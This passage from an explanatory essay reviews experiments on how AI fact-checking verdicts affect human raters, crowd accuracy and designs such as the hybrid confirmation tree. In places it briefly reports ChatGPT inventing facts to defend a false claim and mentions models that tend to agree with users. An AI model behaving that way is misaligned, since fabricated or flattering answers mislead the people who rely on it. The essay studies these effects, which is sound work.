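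Without help, the combined score was 89.7% using individual ratings and 90.3% using majorities. With quotations and search results, the scores were 89.9% and 90.5%. Voting therefore added about four points on the difficult sentences in both cases. With the AI's full output, the combined score using majorities was only 88.9%, so the majority was right on about 69% of the 280 sentences, slightly less often than the individual raters.

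The table compares these results with what three equally accurate raters would achieve if their errors were independent. The majority figures come from rounded scores and could be off by about a point.

| What raters saw | Average rater | Majority | Three raters with independent errors | Dependence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 74% | 78% | 83% | 5 points |
| Search results and quotations | about 76% | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
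| Quotations, reasoning, labels and confidence | 70% | 69% | 78% | 10 points |

Raters' errors seem to have stayed about as correlated as before when they saw evidence without a verdict. When they saw the full output, including the verdict, the penalty from correlated errors roughly doubled and voting no longer helped.

This experiment does not cleanly test independence, because some people may have taken part in more than one version and the sentences had an average of 3.6 raters each, not exactly three. The researchers did not test whether the penalties differed significantly, but they did find that, on a slightly larger set of difficult sentences, majorities who saw the full output were significantly less accurate than unaided majorities.

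The unaided raters' five-point penalty also shows that they were not independent. They could search the web, and many probably found the same pages. Some sentences may also have contained errors that almost anyone would miss. The AI's quotations may have replaced one set of shared sources with another, which would be enough to leave the penalty unchanged.

We can't tell from this what would happen if millions of people saw the same quotations. That depends on how often the quotations mislead most people, and to measure that we would need the share of raters who were right on each sentence. An average of 64% on the AI's mistakes could mean that about 64% of people were right on every one, in which case a majority would correct each mistake. It could also mean that nearly everyone was right on half of them and only 30% were right on the other half.

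### Arguments for both sides

An earlier trial, with the much weaker ChatGPT of mid-2023, had found that its explanations misled people. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims to be hard to verify, and half were true. Different groups saw the claims alone, ten passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's explanation of why the claim was true or false, the explanation and passages together, or two ChatGPT explanations, one for the claim and one against it.

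| What participants saw | ChatGPT's explanation right | ChatGPT's explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation with verdict | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people were right 73% of the time with passages and 74% with an explanation, compared with 59% without help. They took about two and a half minutes per claim with passages and about one minute with explanations. Accuracy was similar overall with the two kinds of help, but it differed on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. Adding passages to the explanation did not significantly reduce the harm from wrong verdicts, so showing people sources without a verdict is different from showing sources beside one, as chatbots often do.

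Explanations for both sides also reduced the harm, but they were less helpful than passages on the claims where ChatGPT's verdict was right. ChatGPT sometimes invented facts to support the wrong side. For the false claim that Joe Torre ranked third in career wins among baseball managers, it wrote a convincing defence with the wrong ranking, although he ranked fifth. The DeepMind debate version had the same weakness, and people were no more accurate with it than without help. (That team notes that it had not trained its AI to argue both sides, and that the text was so long that raters may have ignored it.)

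An AI that gives no verdict can instead offer balanced perspectives, which Anthropic asks of Claude where relevant. This can mean an equally persuasive case for each side, which on a factual question can make a false answer look more plausible than the evidence warrants. The AI can also offer verbatim quotations from real pages. These can mislead by omission, but the AI can't make up their contents if software checks them against the source, as it did in the DeepMind study.

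For 18.5% of the claims, the search returned ten Wikipedia passages that lacked part of the evidence needed to settle the question. Si and colleagues found that people were much less accurate on those claims. If one AI ran the same search for everyone, everyone would lack the same evidence.

### Questions instead of answers

An AI can also ask people questions so that they work out the answer for themselves. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) turned the information behind an AI's classification of a statement into questions for the reader. According to the MIT Media Lab, where they did the work, 210 people judged whether statements were logically valid. Those who got questions were better at spotting flawed statements than those who got no feedback or the AI's recommendation with an explanation. They were also keener to check the information elsewhere.

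Spotting bad logic is different from checking a fact. Someone who reads that burglaries rose because the police chief resigned can notice the weak inference without knowing anything about burglary. But if he lacks the figures, no question will tell him whether burglaries rose. Questions might still help people interpret figures they have. For example, a reader might see the village's 50% rise, from two burglaries to three, differently if the AI asked how many burglaries there had been.

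Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* recommends the technique but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with their own users. The DeepMind study illustrates why such tests need repeating. The AI's full output did not significantly change the first raters' overall accuracy, but it made practised raters less accurate.

### Two possible answers

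Current chatbots are much more capable than those of 2023. Rishub Jain, first author of the DeepMind study, led a follow-up using the newer GPT-5-mini, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The study collected answers from more than 420 people on questions that ranged from specialist science to spotting deception. Some people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, instead of one verdict.

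The researchers showed people evidence without a verdict on questions where the AI was least confident. On the 122 questions kept for the final test, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI was right but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but it is milder than what happened to the DeepMind raters. When the AI was wrong, people who saw two answers did no worse than unaided people but gained little, which is unsurprising if neither suggestion was correct. The researchers found that people tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right, and that they sometimes took a suggestion as a shortcut on tedious questions.

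In another version, the AI split each question into smaller ones and left people to answer those it was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by almost 42 points on graduate-level science. With only 122 questions from eight sources, these changes may be largely due to chance. It is also unclear how much of the AI's opinion people saw, because the paper states in one place that they saw its proposed answers and in another that they did not.

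The follow-up also suggests that relying on people's own judgment would bring limited gains. The AI was wrong on 31.1% of the main test questions. People were right on only about 29% of those (8.9% of all the questions), compared with about 60% of the questions the AI got right. Many of the questions the AI missed were also difficult for people, so withholding its answers to them would not have led most people to the truth.

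### What withholding a verdict costs

Withholding the AI's verdict helps fact-checkers when the AI is wrong but hurts them when it is right. When the AI's label was right, the DeepMind raters were right 79% of the time with quotations alone, compared with 86% when they also saw its reasoning and labels. When the label was wrong, they did about 20 points better with quotations alone. If these rates stayed the same, quotations alone would make the average person more accurate only if the AI was right less than about 75% of the time. The same calculation with Si and colleagues' figures gives about 70%.

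Both thresholds are rough because they assume that people's responses stay the same as the AI improves. But they explain why evidence alone worked best on the 280 sentences, where the AI was right 60.5% of the time. The DeepMind researchers found that some other kinds of help worked better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident. On those sentences, the AI's label was more accurate than any of the people it helped, so someone who only wanted the right answer would have done better to use the label.

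The seven points that individuals lose may not change a large crowd's majority answer if most people still reach the right one, while the 20 points they gain may keep the majority from being wrong. This is the main argument for withholding verdicts on disputed facts, and it applies only where people have enough evidence and skill to be right without them.

An AI can also give away its verdict without stating it. In the study by Si and colleagues, ChatGPT sometimes argued that a claim was true even when asked to explain why it was false. When people explained how they had decided after seeing both sides, 26.9% of their comments said that the two sides agreed. Quotations can also reveal a verdict if nearly all of them support it. When the evidence is one-sided, the quotations should be too, because adding weak ones for balance would mislead people. So withholding the verdict makes less difference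 when the evidence is clearer.

An AI's questions can also reveal its verdict. If it asks a probing question only when it thinks a claim is false, users will soon learn what its questions mean. The order of two suggested answers can influence users as a verdict would, since people tend to settle on the first. A developer could randomise the order for each user. People would still favour the first answer, but it would not be the same answer for everyone, so some of their errors would cancel.

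## Human judgments recorded before the AI's

An AI can state its verdict without influencing people's judgments if they commit to their answers before seeing it. Fact-checkers who saw only quotations lost the benefit of the AI's conclusion. Recording people's answers first keeps that benefit and changes only the order of the judgments.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, propose a procedure of this kind. A person and an AI judge the same yes-or-no question separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

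### How accurate the tree is

Suppose each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent. The tree is then right with probability

pa + p(1 − a)p + (1 − p)ap.

The term pa covers questions that the first person and the AI both get right. The middle term covers questions where the AI is wrong and both people are right. The last term covers questions where the first person is wrong, but the AI and the tie-breaker are right. If p is 0.7 and a is 0.8, the sum is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, so the tree is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 78.4% for a majority of three people. The first person and the AI disagree on 38% of questions, so the tree needs an average of 1.38 people per question.

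The tree is equivalent to a majority vote in which the AI holds one of three votes, so it is more accurate than a majority vote of three people whenever the AI is more accurate than a person. But if the AI is accurate enough, it does better alone. When each person is right 70% of the time, that threshold is about 84%.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six sets of existing judgments about skin cancer, faked videos, world events and criminal rearrest. It beat a majority of three people in all six, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28% to 44% fewer people. It also beat majorities of 15. But the AI alone beat the tree in every dataset.

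Fifteen people with independent errors would have been hard to beat. If each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 95% of the time, while a tree of such people would reach only 91% even with a perfect AI. The result suggests that people in these datasets made many of the same mistakes. In five of the six datasets, Berger and colleagues found that people agreed with one another more than with the AI, after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Replacing one of three people with an AI can help such a group simply because the AI makes different mistakes.

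### Who settles a disagreement

*Beyond AI advice*, by most of the same researchers, compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. It used 10 datasets containing over 41,000 decisions, including dermatologists' diagnoses and judgments of news headlines. The tree was more accurate in all ten. With all cases pooled, the gain was 4.45 percentage points, but more than half of the cases concerned criminal rearrest, where the gain was unusually large. The simple average of the ten gains is about 3.4 points, and in four datasets the margin of error for the gain includes zero.

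According to the paper's main text, the tree needed a tie-breaker in 22% to 49% of cases, though a supplementary table puts the lowest figure at 20%. The researchers simulated the tree by taking answers that people had given without AI, forming every possible pair of people for each case, and adding the AI's answer. A real tie-breaker who knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed might take more care, or might try to guess which answer was the AI's.

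The two arrangements differ only when the first person and the AI disagree, which happened in about a third of cases.

| Who was right when they disagreed | Share of all cases | Advised person ended up right | Tie-breaker was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| The person | 13% | 80% | 47% |

Whether the person or the AI was right, people who received the AI's advice mostly kept their own answer, and tie-breakers sided with the AI more than half the time. Based on these rates, the tree gained 7.8 points from the AI's right answers and lost 4.3 points from its wrong ones.

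If the tie-breakers' mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have been right about equally often in both rows. They did much worse when the AI was wrong, so many of the questions it got wrong must have been hard for people too. Across all the cases the AI got wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people who had AI advice and 17 points less accurate than people without it.

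The tree was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and in those cases the tree was about 10 points more accurate than advised people. If the 10-point gain and the 12-point loss stayed the same, the tree would be more accurate overall as long as the AI was right more than about 53% of the time.

Recording a human judgment first can't fully explain the tree's success, because in six of the ten datasets the advised people had also judged each case alone before they saw the AI's advice. They then had to decide whether to overrule themselves, whereas the tie-breaker had no earlier answer to defend.

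### When advice does better

The tree depends on the tie-breaker being good at the task. In one dataset, people identified fake hotel reviews with only 51% accuracy, while the AI reached 87%. When advised people saw the AI's verdict, they beat the tree in all three versions of the task, and they did best, by about six points, when they were also told how accurate the AI was. In three other versions, the AI pointed out suspicious words or showed similar reviews but gave no verdict. The tree beat advised people in those versions by roughly 11 to 14 points, which suggests how much accuracy people can lose without the AI's verdict when they can hardly do the task themselves.

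Across the five studies in which the same people judged with and without advice, the least accurate third of participants gained eight points by joining a tree instead of taking advice, and the most accurate third gained about two. But people at every level of accuracy did worse in the tree than with advice if their tie-breaker came from the least accurate third. The researchers suggest saving experts for tie-breaking, since a hospital would then need its senior doctors only for disputed cases.

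Advice can also do better than the tree if people are good at telling when the AI is right. In the example with p = 0.7 and a = 0.8, people who followed advice at the rates in the table would be right about 75% of the time, seven percentage points less than the tree. They would match the tree if they adopted 64% of the AI's right answers instead of 34% and still rejected 80% of its wrong ones.

The tree also prevents people from learning from the AI while they work. By the formula, a tree combining an AI with medical trainees who had read lung scans without it would be right about 82% of the time. Committees of three trainees who had used the AI both in training and while reading the scans were right 88.8% of the time, but they needed three people per scan, compared with about 1.4 for the tree.

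### Advice from a panel of AIs

A person who wants a second opinion could ask another AI instead of another person. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested this with 348 participants in Japan, who made predictions about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone wanted to see a speed-dating partner again. For each of 50 questions, participants answered alone, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer.

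Each AI was right on exactly 35 of the 50 questions, and participants were right about 64% of the time on their own. With three AIs instead of one, accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% on the income task and from 64% to 68% on the dating task, but did not change significantly on the reoffending task. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

If the AIs' errors had been independent, a majority vote among three would have been right 78% of the time, and among five, 84%. Their errors probably overlapped, because all the AIs for a task were small models trained on the same 500 records. The participants also used the larger panel badly. When five AIs split three to two, reading their advice did not significantly improve participants' accuracy.

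People's reactions depended heavily on whether the AIs agreed. The table shows how people reacted to panels of three AIs when the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Kept a right answer against a unanimous panel | Kept a right answer against a 2–1 majority | Adopted a unanimous panel's right answer | Adopted a 2–1 majority's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
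| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

On all three tasks, most participants gave up a right answer when all three AIs contradicted it. If a large crowd behaved the same way, a unanimous but wrong panel would leave the majority wrong even if everyone had started out right. These percentages are rough because each task had only about 30 participants with a panel of three, and those participants differed greatly from one another.

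When one AI dissented, the others influenced participants less. A developer who showed several models' answers would therefore do better to display their disagreements than to reduce the answers to one consensus. But commercial models often share mistakes, so a panel may agree unanimously on a wrong answer. Tsuchiya and Baba also warn that someone could run many copies of an AI to create an artificial majority. Giving the AIs names, faces and a conversational tone did not significantly change participants' accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

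### Asking chatbot users for their answer first

A public chatbot could use half of the tree by asking users what they think before it replies. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) tried this in *ChatBench* with questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment. They randomly assigned people either to answer first and then talk to a chatbot or to go straight to the chatbot. Among those who answered first, 54% of wrong answers became right after the conversation and 10% of right answers became wrong. At these rates, a group that began with 60% of its answers right would end with about 76% right.

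The experiment used two chatbots, GPT-4o and a much weaker model, whose accuracy on their own differed by 25 percentage points. People who went straight to the chatbot were nine points more accurate with GPT-4o than with the weaker model, while the gap was five points for people who answered first. They may have depended less on the AI, but the four-point difference between the gaps could be due to chance.

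An experiment on shopping also suggests that the order matters. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people an AI summary of a product's reviews and some of the reviews themselves, in random order. The summary influenced people more when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants were giving opinions about dog leashes and cameras, with no correct answer, so the result may not carry over to questions of fact.

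People who answer first are still influenced by what they read next. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, participants moved on average about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and time pressure increased the AI's influence. Moves of that size can improve everyone's estimate and still make the crowd's average worse, as in the earlier example with four people.

The crowd therefore keeps its independence only in people's first answers, and only if somebody collects and combines them. Estimize does something like this when it hides other people's forecasts from its users. If a chatbot company published the majority answer from its users' first responses on burglaries, the AI's later replies would not have influenced the result. However, the result would also lack the AI's knowledge and would still reflect mistakes that users had picked up from the same newspapers.

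The next table compares pooling with two other things people might do after answering alone. They might read the AI's verdict and perhaps change their minds, at the rates found in *Beyond AI advice*, or they might build a private tree by asking a friend who has not consulted the AI whenever they and the AI disagree. Each figure is the share of a very large crowd that must be right at first for the majority to be right at the end.

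| What everyone does after answering | When the AI is wrong | When the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and somebody pools the first answers | over 50% | over 50% |
| Reads the verdict and perhaps changes their mind | over 63% | over 24% |
| Asks a friend if the AI disagrees | over 71% | over 29% |

Asking a friend makes an individual more accurate but can make the majority less accurate. Suppose again that people are right 70% of the time on every question and the AI 80% of the time. Someone who asks a friend to break the tie whenever the AI disagrees is right 82.6% of the time. But when the AI is wrong, this person ends up right only if both they and the friend were right on their own, which happens 49% of the time. If everyone did the same, the majority would be wrong whenever the AI was, so it would be right only 80% of the time, while the majority of the first answers would almost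 always be right.

An accurate AI can reasonably have a third of the vote in a single hospital decision, but here the same AI has a vote in every household's decision tree.

A chatbot that collects a user's first answer must keep it from the model until the model has produced its own, because a model that tends to agree with users would not otherwise give an independent answer. Some people will already have heard an AI's answer from a friend or an earlier conversation, so their first answer will not be independent of it.

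Users who know a reply is coming may also type anything to get past the question. Random guesses would do little harm in a very large crowd. If four fifths of people guessed between two options and the rest were right 60% of the time, 52% of all answers would be right, which is enough for a reliable majority among millions. Guesses that lean the same way, such as always choosing the first option, would do more harm, though the chatbot could shuffle the options.

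Users should also be able to answer "I don't know". In the film experiments, access to a chatbot nearly eliminated that answer. Marcoccia and colleagues found that paying people for accuracy restored only some of those answers, whether people had to ask for the AI's advice or saw it automatically. Asking users before the AI replies would record their doubt while they still feel it.

Pooled first answers could also help identify questions that need a closer look. In the earlier example, the crowd was wrong on the 20% of questions with misleading evidence. If its AI adviser were right 90% of the time on every kind of question, the majority and the AI would agree on 74% of questions and both be right on 97% of those. On the 26% where they disagreed, the AI would be right about twice as often as the crowd.

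When a doctor and the AI disagree, a hospital can ask another doctor to make the final decision. No one can settle disagreements in public opinion this way. A statistics office or a newspaper could investigate the disputed questions and publish its findings, but people would still have to decide whether to believe them, and many might ask the same AI.
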